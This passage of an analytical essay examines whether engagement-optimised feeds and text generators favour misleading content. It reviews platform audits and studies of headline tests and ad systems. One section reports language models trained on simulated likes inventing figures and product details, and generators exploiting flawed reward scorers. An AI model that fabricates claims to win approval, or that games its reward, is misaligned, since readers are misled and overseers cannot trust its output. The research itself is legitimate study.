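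High-credibility accounts have many more followers than low-credibility ones (about nine times as many on X), and large accounts often get fewer reactions per follower. Science Feedback therefore compared accounts of similar size, and the low-credibility accounts still got more engagement per follower.

On X, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, accounts in neither group got more interactions per follower than low-credibility accounts did, which is harder to square with the name "misinformation premium". The ratio probably reflects, in part, that people react less to professional news organisations than to individuals with opinions, whether or not those opinions come with false claims. On Facebook and YouTube, however, low-credibility accounts did better than both other groups. The averages also cover everything an account posted, including its accurate posts, so they don't show that the false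 posts were the popular ones.

Low-quality American news outlets also drew more engagement per post on Facebook than higher-quality ones. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 national news organisations from 2016 to early 2025. Low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post, compared with 1,433 for medium-quality and 915 for high-quality outlets. High-quality outlets posted about twice as much, which could have spread their readers' reactions across more posts. Talaga and colleagues also warn that a few very large outlets dominate averages like these.

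### Accurate stories that mislead

Both approaches can miss the second kind of headline in the Eastmere example, which was literally true but led readers to a false conclusion. A fact-checker would find no false statement to refute, and the publisher may have an excellent rating.

The best evidence that such stories matter is *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, by Allen, Watts and Rand (2024). They estimated how much Facebook content had reduced Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. A story's total effect depends on how much it sways each person who sees it and how many people see it, so they estimated the two separately. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they measured how vaccine headlines changed people's stated intentions to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend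 the estimates to 13,206 links, and combined these with Facebook's figures on views.

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more damaging per view, but they made up only about 0.3% of views of the vaccine links. Allen and colleagues estimate that unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total. The most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, a death that health authorities were investigating. Nearly 55 million people saw it on Facebook, about six times the views of all the flagged stories combined.

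The doctor did die and the authorities did investigate, but readers who took the story as a sign that the vaccines were dangerous were misled about the risk. The newspaper probably didn't intend this. The study estimates effects on intentions to vaccinate, not on false beliefs, and some readers may have become warier without believing anything untrue. It also doesn't compare the story's engagement with that of an equally prominent reassuring one. It does show that misleading news can reach an enormous audience through a reputable publisher, and that a count of flagged falsehoods would leave out most of the problem.

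Exaggeration gets past fact-checkers in a similar way. In *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?*, Yu, Chen and Wang (2026) give the example of a commentator who correctly reports that markets fell by 0.3% but calls it a "CATASTROPHIC COLLAPSE". They used a classifier to look for such language in 13,060 posts from 330 accounts on six platforms. On the Chinese network Weibo, posts that contained it got modestly more engagement than other posts by the same accounts. This result is tentative because the classifier's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, and hardly at all on two of the five types of distortion. The classifier also detects wording typical of exaggeration without checking what happened, so some of the "distorted" posts may have described real catastrophes.

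Yu and colleagues found 3.5 times as much distortion in the top five replies to posts on X as in the posts themselves, or 1.5 times as much for the same length of text. A feed can therefore show an accurate post alongside exaggerated replies.

### What wins clicks

In studies that compare posts, both the story and its presentation differ from post to post. Upworthy ran randomised tests of different headlines for the same article, so if one headline got more clicks than another, the headline was the cause.

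*LOLA* reproduces a test of headlines for an article about gas drilling and New York's water. The headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 showings (0.56%). A rival headline called Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking" and got 34 clicks from 2,734 (1.24%). This is an example of what the second premise describes, since the winning headline's claim about Ono's importance is surely false if taken literally, although most readers would probably discount it.

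In the other test in the same sample, however, the more popular headline made no important factual claim. It promised a cartoon that would help people who are afraid of gay people, and it had a click rate of 2.9%. The other headline said that having an older brother makes a man more likely to be gay, a factual claim that readers could easily take too far, and it had a click rate of 1.0%.

Across the whole archive, researchers have found headline features that tend to raise or lower click rates. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, estimated that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised its click rate by 2.3%. A study that Jung and An cite found that numerals raised click rates by 5.2%. Question marks lower click rates, yet the language model Jung and An tested tended to choose question headlines when they simply asked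 it to pick.

This was the eight-billion-parameter model whose accuracy rose from 53.7% to 86.5% after training on real clicks. Size was not the main obstacle, since a version with only 0.6 billion parameters was right 83.2% of the time after training, whereas Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable commercial model, was right 72.1% of the time when asked once. An optimiser with access to click records can therefore learn things about an audience that a good general knowledge of people doesn't supply. How much it can learn depends on the measure. Training also helped the model predict likes on short videos, but the model predicted watch time little better than chance.

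The tests show that wording alone can double or triple the click rate of the same article. A misleading headline could therefore beat an accurate one, as seems to have happened in the fracking test. But the tests don't show that misleading headlines generally get more clicks. Headlines with negative words or numerals can be accurate, and the archive records impressions and clicks but not whether each headline fitted its article. To test this directly, researchers could have people rate the accuracy of rival headlines, then compare the ratings with the clicks. Even that would not establish what today's readers click on, because the archive comes from one American publisher between 2013 and 2015, whose readers arrived mostly through social networks.

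### Whether ranking spreads it further

If audiences react more to some misleading posts, a system that ranks by predicted reactions should show those posts to more people. Facebook provided an early test in January 2018, when it changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of strengthening ties between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, from internal company documents, that the new formula gave a like one point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment as many as 30.

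Facebook's researchers warned in internal memos that the formula was having other effects. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it did well. This is a clear example of a benign objective with a bad side effect, but the memos mostly reported correlations, and misinformation could be common among reshares under any formula.

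Facebook's change to its "angry" reaction is better evidence about cause and effect. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* that Facebook's data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020 the company cut the reaction's weight to zero. According to its data scientists, users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. Outsiders could not repeat the analysis, but a fall in misinformation after Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions is close to what the second premise predicts.

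Later changes at Facebook were much bigger. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, when Meta was deliberately showing people less news and political content. Low-quality outlets lost the most. News organisations did not post less, and reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose. After Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets. Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw the posts, but a fall this large, confined to news, is hard to explain except by ranking. It shows that a platform can take away an advantage that unreliable outlets have with their audience.

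#### The 2020 election experiment

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran what should have been the cleanest test, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* With Meta's cooperation, they switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, while others kept the normal ranked feed. If engagement ranking promotes unreliable news, the chronological group should have seen less of it.

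On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although it showed them less uncivil content on Facebook. People also spent much less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes and knowledge did not change measurably.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) disputed what readers could conclude from this. During the experiment, after the election, Facebook introduced temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues show that these measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed used as the comparison, so the chronological feed may have looked worse than it would have against Facebook's ordinary ranking. Talaga and colleagues mention a separate analysis of browsing by 1.3 million Americans, which found that Facebook's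 change of November 2020 reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on those publishers' month-to-month traffic.

The objection limits how far the result applies, but it doesn't show that the opposite is true. Even in normal times, Facebook's ranking both maximised engagement and demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The experiment compared a chronological feed with engagement ranking plus various corrections, so it provides little evidence about engagement ranking on its own, which is what the argument is about. A chronological feed also favours accounts that post often, so it isn't a neutral comparison.

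#### Audits of X

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on Twitter as outside researchers. They collected the posts ranked at the top of each participant's feed and the posts a chronological feed would have shown, then asked participants about both. The ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, but participants did not prefer its political posts. The study shows that higher engagement does not always mean higher satisfaction. Hostile posts can be true, however, and the study did not measure accuracy.

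In *Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content*, Corsi (2024) analysed about 2.7 million posts on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. Corsi compared how often Twitter showed posts that linked to low-credibility sites with how often it showed other posts with similar levels of engagement and followers. Twitter showed the low-credibility posts more often overall, mainly because of popular posts by accounts with large followings. The study was observational, so the two groups could differ in ways other than credibility.

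By contrast, Li and Gao reported that low-credibility posts about the 2024 election got on average only about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones. The two results are compatible, because their figure does not adjust for the number of followers, and reputable news organisations have many more. Mosleh and colleagues' result falls in between. On X, users' links to low-quality sites got more views than their links to high-quality ones, but low quality was only a fifth as strongly associated with views as with likes and reshares. People liked and reshared those posts more than the extra views can explain, and the feed turned only part of that extra engagement into reach.

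Li and Gao's data also suggest why the feed might not pass on all of it. For posts with the same total engagement, their reconstruction of the 2023 ranking model predicted that users were more likely to retweet the low-credibility ones (a probability of 0.323 against 0.303) and to like them (0.485 against 0.466), but less likely to reply (0.238 against 0.282). X gave replies by far the largest weight, so the low-credibility posts had a lower average score, 3.94 against 4.42. If X had kept its weights for likes and retweets and given no weight to anything else, the low-credibility posts would have scored higher.

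The same posts can therefore score higher than others on one measure of engagement and lower on another. X has since cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to the values it published in August 2026. When Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation, the gap in exposure between the two kinds of post hardly changed.

#### TikTok and YouTube

The figures for TikTok and YouTube show what people see and react to, but there is no comparison feed to isolate the effect of ranking. Science Feedback's consortium searched for posts on health, climate, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. Fact-checkers labelled 500 posts per platform and country, sampled in proportion to their views. Of the posts labelled credible, unverifiable or misleading, about 25% on TikTok and 12% on YouTube were misleading. The share was 15% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on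 LinkedIn.

The consortium chose topics that attract misinformation, and half of the search terms were either ambiguous or typical of misleading claims, so these figures are not shares of everything people watch. They do show that misleading videos reach large audiences on platforms that recommend content by predicted interest. AI-generated images or video appeared in 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube.

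Accounts that spread such content can also earn money from it. Of the 103 low-credibility YouTube channels eligible for a share of advertising revenue, 83 appeared to receive it. That income gives their owners another reason to repeat whatever drew views.

Science Feedback's *An unfair algorithmic advantage* followed 195 accounts in the first half of 2024 and found that, relative to followers, low-credibility accounts had 3.2 times the engagement of high-credibility ones on Facebook and 1.4 times the views on YouTube. It argues that platforms are largely responsible for how far accounts over- or underperform relative to their follower counts. Mosleh and colleagues' result on Mastodon counts against this view, because the advantage appeared there without any ranking. But that advantage was only 7%, so a user preference of that size would not account for Science Feedback's figures. Both could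 be partly right, since ranking can enlarge an existing preference. The accounts may also differ in style, subject and kind of follower, which could affect engagement regardless of ranking or accuracy.

### Why the results clash

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring engagement in different ways: per follower, per post or in total. Suppose a national newspaper has a million followers and posts 40 times a day, getting 1,300 interactions per post. A conspiracy page has 100,000 followers and posts five times a day, getting 1,200 interactions per post. The page's posts get about nine times as many interactions per follower, but the newspaper gets slightly more per post and far more in total, at 52,000 a day against 6,000. Depending on the measure, someone could truthfully report that misinformation gets much more engagement, has no advantage or accounts for a small share.

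A feed choosing a user's next post compares the reactions it expects from showing each candidate. The relevant measure is therefore engagement per view for that user, under the platform's own weights, and none of these figures measures exactly that. Mosleh and colleagues' results for X come closest, since users' low-quality links gained more in reactions than in views. But they are averages over many different stories, while the second premise requires only that the misleading item earns more engagement in some cases.

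The results also depend on how posts are labelled. Most of these studies judge a post by the site it links to or the account it comes from. *False memories to fake news* (2026) criticises relying on links because this ignores anything that doesn't link to a known unreliable site and treats everything such a site publishes as untrue. In Li and Gao's collection of 40 million posts, only 2.2% had a label. An invented quotation in a screenshot would have none, and a post linking to the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor would probably have counted as reliable. An accurate football result from a disreputable site would be labelled unreliable. Errors like these could hide a real advantage for misleading content or create a false one, depending on which kind is more common. Using verdicts on individual claims avoids this problem, but the results then depend again on which claims fact-checkers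 choose to check, and true stories that mislead are still missed.

Finally, the platforms that researchers can observe already act against misinformation. Facebook ranks some posts lower, and X lets users attach corrective notes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* compares the engagement of posts that received a note with an estimate of what it would have been without one, and finds sizeable reductions. Any study of false posts on X today therefore measures their engagement after some of them have been corrected. Even if false posts get no more engagement than true ones in such a study, they might get more in a system that optimises for engagement and has no such correction.

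## Programs trained to write what audiences prefer

In October 2025, El and Zou avoided the complications of real platforms by training language models to write what readers prefer, then comparing the models' new posts with ones they wrote before training. Their experiment is close to a working version of the view-maximising program, except that they told their models to stick to the facts.

### Training on simulated likes

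El and Zou used two freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about eight billion parameters, which was small even in 2025. They gave the models news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 1,024 for training and a different 1,024 for testing, and prompted them to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

For each training article, a model wrote two posts, reasoning before each one. Twenty simulated readers then chose the post they would "like". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all twenty from short character sketches, some of which described film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The readers saw both posts but not the article, and wrote down their thoughts as well as their choice.

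El and Zou tried two ways of training the model on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular post and trained the model to produce text like the one most readers preferred. In the second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each reader had thought of the two posts. Unlike a vote alone, a reader's comment can show which part of a post worked.

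Nobody in this procedure set out to reward false statements. The researchers asked for faithful posts, and the simulated readers picked the posts they liked without being able to check them. None of the people involved intended to deceive, though whether the models could have is a separate question.

The trained and untrained models then wrote posts about the test articles. The simulated readers compared the two models' posts, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked each post for what El and Zou call disinformation. In the table, a win rate of 50% means the readers chose each model's posts equally often. The last column converts the percentages into approximate numbers of posts.

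| Model | Training | Win rate against untrained model | Posts flagged | Flagged per 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% | 17 |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 41 |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 49 |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% | 80 |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 68 |
| Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 57 |

The paper's abstract reports the most dramatic of these results, a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This result is for Qwen trained with text feedback, whose flagged posts rose from 17 to 49, or one extra in every 32 posts. If training had made no difference, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the training probably changed what Qwen wrote. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the judge flagged fewer of them.

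### What the judge counted

GPT-4o was told to check whether a post introduced "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that the source text did not explicitly contain, not whether the post was true. This is a reasonable way to catch invented figures but a poor measure of how misleading a post is. One article in the dataset mentions that the French Open has been at Roland Garros since 1928. The judge could flag a post about "more than 80 years" of history there, even though it would be accurate. Of the four headlines about Eastmere's water, the judge ought to catch "Half of Eastmere's taps fail lead test", but it would have no reason to flag the one about a catastrophe or the one that was misleading even though every word was true.

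El and Zou checked the judge against human labels on 20 social media posts, and the two agreed on 18, which is decent for a simple question. But the judge flagged only 17 of 1,024 posts. If it was wrong about even 1% of the rest, the correct count would be about ten higher, and a sample of 20 is far too small to rule that out.

The paper's example of disinformation on social media concerns a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta. The source article reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model's post called the explosion deadly but gave no figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured, which matched the article. After text feedback, the post said the bombing had killed 80.

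The number 80 was not in the article, and El and Zou argue that precision matters morally and politically in reports like this. But the number seems unlikely to mislead anyone much, because it is less than 3% above the reported minimum and a toll of "at least 78" may well rise. It is also hardly misleading by Weatherall and O'Connor's definition, since the flagged post would give readers a better idea of the scale of the attack than the untrained model's post would. Some of the other 48 flagged posts may be much worse, but we can't tell how many from the rates alone.

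### Other tasks and a second audience

The same researchers also trained the models to write sales pitches for electronics and short speeches for election candidates. They had GPT-4o check the output from all three tasks for five kinds of problem: misrepresentation in sales pitches, populist language and invented numbers in speeches, and invented numbers and encouragement of dangerous or illegal behaviour in social media posts. With two models and two training methods, there were 20 comparisons, and the problem became more common in 18 of them. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts.

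Not all of these problems are misinformation. The judge's test for populism was language such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which a candidate can use without saying anything false. The sales results are more relevant. After text feedback, one pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. A customer could easily buy the case because of that detail, so the pitch is a better example of misleading text than the Quetta post.

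In an appendix, El and Zou repeated the experiment with different simulated readers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Training made the posts, speeches and pitches more popular with this audience too, but the problems increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. Populist language and misrepresentation rose in every case, though misrepresentation rose by at most about a dozen pitches in 1,024, and usually by far less. Invented numbers in social media posts became more common in only one of four comparisons, again for Qwen with text feedback, where the rate rose from 2.70% to 4.79%. El and Zou conclude that this effect depends on how the audience is described.

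The appendix also shows how noisy the rates are. The untrained models had no contact with either audience, so their rates should have been the same in both halves of the experiment, but the judge flagged 7.78% of untrained Llama's posts in one half and 5.86% in the other. That 1.9-point difference is nearly as big as the 2.3-point fall after text feedback, so training may not have lowered Llama's rate at all. Qwen's rise with text feedback is more solid because it appeared with both audiences. Still, the paper's error margins come from running the judge three times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if someone retrained the models.

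All four models trained with text feedback ended up with between 4.8% and 5.7% of their posts flagged, although they had started anywhere from 1.7% to 7.8%. This method trained them all on comments by the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so they may have converged because they picked up some of its habits. The experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Only one test of appeal used real people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches by Llama, one written before training with text feedback and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the result with simulated customers. This is useful evidence that simulated readers can predict the appeal of a sales pitch, but not that real people would prefer the trained models' social media posts or overlook an invented death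 toll. El and Zou note that real users have outside knowledge and might penalise fabrication.

### Whether further training alone could explain the result

The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones, but any further training can change a model, however the training text was chosen. Separating the effect of readers' preferences from the effect of training in general would require a second set of models trained the same way on randomly chosen posts. El and Zou do not describe such a control.

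Some arithmetic suggests that this matters. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's posts contain an invented number, and that such a post beats a post without one with probability $w$. When the model writes two posts for each article and the researchers keep the winner, the fraction of winning posts with an invented number is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)w.$$

The first term covers the cases where both posts contain invented numbers, and the second covers the cases where only one does. For untrained Qwen, $p$ was 1.66%. If posts with invented numbers won every time, they would make up 3.3% of the winners. If they won 60% of the time, which is more plausible, they would make up 2.0%. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would match their rate, but after rejection fine-tuning Qwen's rate was 4.0%. Chance could easily explain the difference between 3.3% and 4.0%, but the difference between 2.0% and 4.0%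 is harder to attribute to chance. That larger difference suggests that Qwen did more than copy a preference for invented numbers.

One possibility is that readers liked posts with figures, accurate or not. Qwen would then have learned to include more figures, some of which were wrong. The Quetta posts fit this explanation, since the untrained model gave no death toll and both trained versions did. If so, engagement optimisation would still have caused the errors, though indirectly. The other possibility is that training a model on social media posts makes it more prone to errors, whichever posts are used.

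A study of Moltbook, a site like Reddit on which AI agents write nearly all the posts, provides some evidence for this second possibility. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 232,000 posts from the site. At the strongest of three levels of training, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. The score fell almost as far, to 21.4%, when they trained the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts, which suggests that most of the drop did not depend on AI agents having written the text. Brach and colleagues had not selected either set of posts for popularity, so a model can become less truthful by imitating social media without any optimisation for engagement.

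El and Zou's result may have a different cause. Their models learned from at most 1,024 winning posts per task, which the models had written themselves, and this should change them much less than training on hundreds of thousands of posts by others. TruthfulQA also tests whether a model repeats misconceptions, which is different from adding numbers to a summary. Brach and colleagues used only one model and one test of truthfulness, but their study does establish that an untrained model is not a good enough comparison.

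Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, trained one version of a Llama model on the 10% most-liked comments under Brazilian videos about climate change and, as a control, another on comments picked at random. They estimated how many likes a generated comment would get by looking up the real comment that most resembled it. The version trained on popular comments scored 7.25 likes and the control 2.20, so selecting for likes had an effect beyond that of training on comments.

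The researchers measured only estimated popularity, not truthfulness, but they also trained separate versions on comments by people who accepted climate change and people who denied it. The acceptance version scored an estimated 3.23 likes and the denial version 1.91, while a version trained on more extreme denial scored 2.37. These estimates are rough, since a comment can resemble a popular one without being popular itself. If they are about right, a program that selected the version with the most expected likes would have picked the one trained on comments by people who accepted climate change.

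### Advertising systems with and without a reward for correctness

The best evidence on the effect of adding or removing an engagement-like reward comes from advertising. Baidu, the Chinese search company, uses a language model to write the text of search ads. *RELATE* reports the effects of adding rewards one at a time with the same training method. The business reward was the predicted conversion rate, the share of showings expected to lead to a click and then to a purchase or similar action. "Semantic quality" combines three rewards, which favour relevance to the advertised product, penalise factual errors, and discourage risky content such as exaggerated or misleading claims.

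| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversion added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Semantic quality added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties tied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted conversion rate and lowered semantic quality by a quarter. Training in general can't explain these changes, because the version in the first row had the same kind of training without that reward. When the developers added rewards for semantic quality, that quality recovered completely, but the predicted conversion rate fell by more than 40%. Similarly, penalising falsity in the invented headline example removed most of the extra clicks. As in that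 example, some of the gain remained, and the final version's predicted rate was still well above that of the version in the first row.

These numbers don't show that the conversion reward made the ads less true. Semantic quality is a combined score, so it could have fallen because the ads drifted away from the product without saying anything false about it. The scores also come from automated measures like those the developers used as rewards, so a high score partly means that the model had learned to satisfy such measures. Conversion is also a narrower target than engagement, because an ad gains nothing from people who click and then leave.

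Live results suggest that a company can improve both the performance and the correctness of an outdated system, even though the rewards for the two conflict during training. According to *RELATE*, 94.0% of the finished system's ads passed Baidu's automated check for compliance and risk, compared with 73.0% of ads from an older model that had learned from ads with high click rates. The new system's conversion rate was also 9.19% higher. In 300 comparisons with a more recent predecessor, human judges found the new system's text better in 49% of cases and worse in 9%, taking into account whether it made sense and sounded natural.

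Meta's AdLlama, which raised click-through rates by 6.7%, was not rewarded for correctness. Jiang and colleagues discuss accuracy only in terms of how well the scoring model predicted clicks. After learning from about seven million pairs of ads, it picked the text with more clicks from a new pair about 57% of the time. They mainly analyse clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations that advertisers created. None of these measures whether AdLlama's suggestions were more or less factually accurate than the earlier model's.

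A scoring model only slightly better than a coin toss was enough to raise clicks for tens of thousands of advertisers. The model also had flaws that training could exploit. Jiang and colleagues found that the predicted score kept rising during training even after the text became irrelevant or repetitive. They dealt with this by monitoring a second scoring model, trained on different data, and by asking people to compare a small number of samples. These precautions work well against gibberish but would probably be less effective against a fluent exaggeration that does attract clicks, because both scoring models would rate it highly and a person who doesn't know the product might not notice anything wrong.

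Alibaba's system for writing product titles learns from tests of its own output, which makes it more like the program in the thought experiment. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* describes how the company showed each item's machine-written and human-written titles to different users. When the machine-written title got more clicks, the developers used the pair to train the system on what to write and what to avoid. Their first attempt beat human titles only 42.1% of the time, because many items had too few views for a reliable comparison. They then generated more varied titles and gave more weight to differences that were large and held up in a repeat test. The resulting system raised the click-through rate by 1.11% over human-written titles.

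### What advertisements can show about news

These systems settle a practical question about the argument's first premise by showing that companies can train a text generator on people's reactions and that real people then react more. Baidu's results also show that text quality can suffer when the reward doesn't measure it. But none of this shows how often misleading *news* would beat accurate news.

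Advertisers usually know their product, and Meta's system lets them edit a text before approving it, so they are in a good position to catch a feature that AdLlama invented. An advertiser might approve a false claim because it sells, but then someone involved intends to deceive, or at least doesn't mind deceiving. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads than those with the earlier model, which suggests that they liked what it wrote, though not that they checked it carefully.

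People who read an ad know that an advertiser is trying to sell them something, and they can complain or return the product if it isn't as described. Someone who reads a wrong account of a distant event may never find out, so in this respect the risk is probably higher for news than for advertising. But exaggerating a product's benefits can bring in money directly, while a publisher may gain nothing by exaggerating a council meeting. It is unclear which difference matters more.

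The programs also differ in the range of texts they can write. AdLlama rewrites an advertiser's own words, so it is unlikely to write a fabricated news report, however many clicks one would get. Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken's imagined program has no such restriction. Search advertising may be a closer match to it. *RELATE* describes people who type in factual questions and see ads that combine some explanation with an offer of services. A mistake in that explanation could mislead readers about the world much as a mistake in a news item could.

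### Headlines, with and without a limit on clickbait

Researchers have also trained programs to write attractive news headlines, though they have tended to measure style rather than accuracy. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a program to write sensational headlines for Chinese news texts. They had no direct measure of sensationalism, so they first trained a scorer to distinguish real headlines that had drawn many comments from plain ones written by a summarising program. The scorer agreed with human labels on 65% of 100 headlines. They then used its score as the reward for training the headline generator.

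Maximising the reward alone worked badly. One output read, in translation, "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", and the scorer gave it 0.99996 out of 1. Xu and colleagues addressed this by mixing the reward with imitation of existing headlines, relying more on imitation when the existing headline was already sensational. Human raters called 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational. The raters also judged the headlines' fluency, but the researchers didn't ask them whether the headlines were true.

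A model can write a false headline without being rewarded for attracting attention. One comparison model in that study had learned by imitating the more sensational headlines in the data. Given an article about Shanghai officials investigating Nikon over a camera that left black spots on photographs, it wrote that Nikon had started an investigation. The model confused who did what, as in the Google Discover headline about a drone ban. If a reward-trained model had made the same error, a researcher who saw only its output might well have blamed the reward.

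A more recent project tries to make headlines attractive while holding clickbait back. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, start from the idea that clickbait is an excess of devices that journalists use legitimately, such as emphasis, emotion and leaving part of the story for the article. Their method leaves the language model itself unchanged and adjusts its choice of each next word $y$ after the words $x$ that it has already written. It ranks candidate words by

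$$\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda_{\text{pos}} S_{\text{pos}} - \lambda_{\text{neg}} S_{\text{cb}}.$$

The first term is the model's score before any adjustment. $S_{\text{pos}}$ measures how strongly the headline so far uses the desired devices, $S_{\text{cb}}$ is the estimated probability that it is clickbait, and the two $\lambda$ values set how strongly the formula rewards those devices and penalises clickbait. Setting $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ to zero removes the penalty. The clickbait scorer was trained on Reuters headlines and exaggerated versions of them written by GPT-4o-mini. It could tell the two apart almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because one set had been deliberately exaggerated.

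Aperstein and colleagues conclude that clickbait is not inevitable when optimising for engagement. It is plausible that a program could optimise for engagement without producing clickbait, but their evidence for this is thin. They present a few pairs of example headlines and leave human ratings and real engagement figures to future work.

In some examples, the headline written with the brake on was more misleading. For the story "Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says", the version without the brake was a question about what was behind the Pentagon's investment, and it kept the $450 million figure. With the brake on, the headline became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" This version omits the figure and would lead a reader to expect an article about wasted public money, which nothing in the original headline suggests.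 The clickbait scorer could not detect the mismatch because it processes only the headline, not the article.

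## Intent to deceive, and who could have it

A program wrote the misleading headline about Lockheed Martin's contract, but a journalist could have written the same words, either to make readers suspect waste or in haste, with no such aim. The text alone rarely shows whether anyone intended to deceive. Testing the argument's fourth premise, that nobody between the objective and the reader need aim to create a false belief, requires examining the aims and information of the people and programs involved.

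### Five states of mind

Suppose a news site runs the headline "Tests find lead above legal limit in Eastmere tap water", and readers wrongly conclude that the town's water is unsafe. Someone who helped cause this could be in any of five states of mind.

- They act with *purpose* if they want readers to have the false belief, either for its own sake or because it will get them something else, such as clicks.
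- They act with *knowledge* if they are practically certain that readers will form the belief, although their plan doesn't rely on it.
- They are *reckless* if they see a serious risk of it and go ahead without a good reason.
- They are *negligent* if they don't see the risk but a reasonably careful person in their position would have.
- They are in *blameless ignorance* if they don't see the risk and nobody could fairly expect them to.

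In the fourth premise, "intent to deceive" means having deception as a purpose, not merely knowing that it will result. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate this distinction with Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but he doesn't intend to destroy it, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Some legal writers also use the term "indirect intent" for the almost certain side effects of what a person sets out to do. If indirect intent counted, a publisher who was sure that a headline would mislead would intend to mislead. Fewer cases would then satisfy the premise, though cases of negligence and ignorance still would.

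The table applies the five states to each link in the chain.

| Link | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence | Blameless ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Rewards alarm because frightened readers click | Has tests showing that some winning headlines will mislead | Suspects this and launches anyway | Never thinks of checking | Checks competently and finds nothing |
| Company | Keeps the program because it misleads profitably | Keeps it despite knowing that it will mislead | Brushes off early complaints | Has no way to receive complaints | Relies on careful tests and has had no complaints |
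| Program | Uses readers' fear to get the click | Predicts the fear but doesn't need it | Represents a risk of misleading and ignores it | Hard to apply, since any lapse seems to be the designer's or company's | Represents only words and clicks |
| Creator | Wants readers to fear the water | Is sure they will, but only wants a short headline | Sees that they might and leaves it | Doesn't compare the headline with the article | Relies on a reputable laboratory's mistaken report |
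| Sharer | Wants to frighten the neighbours | Knows they will be frightened, but only wants to look informed | Doubts the story and shares it | Shares it without reading past the headline | Reads a careful-looking article that is wrong |

The fourth premise requires that nobody is in the first column. It allows people in any other column, so a case can satisfy the premise even if someone in it behaved badly. People at different links tend to know different things. A designer may know that the program sometimes misleads but never see this headline, and an editor who sees it may not know why the program selected it.

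### The tabloid and its staff

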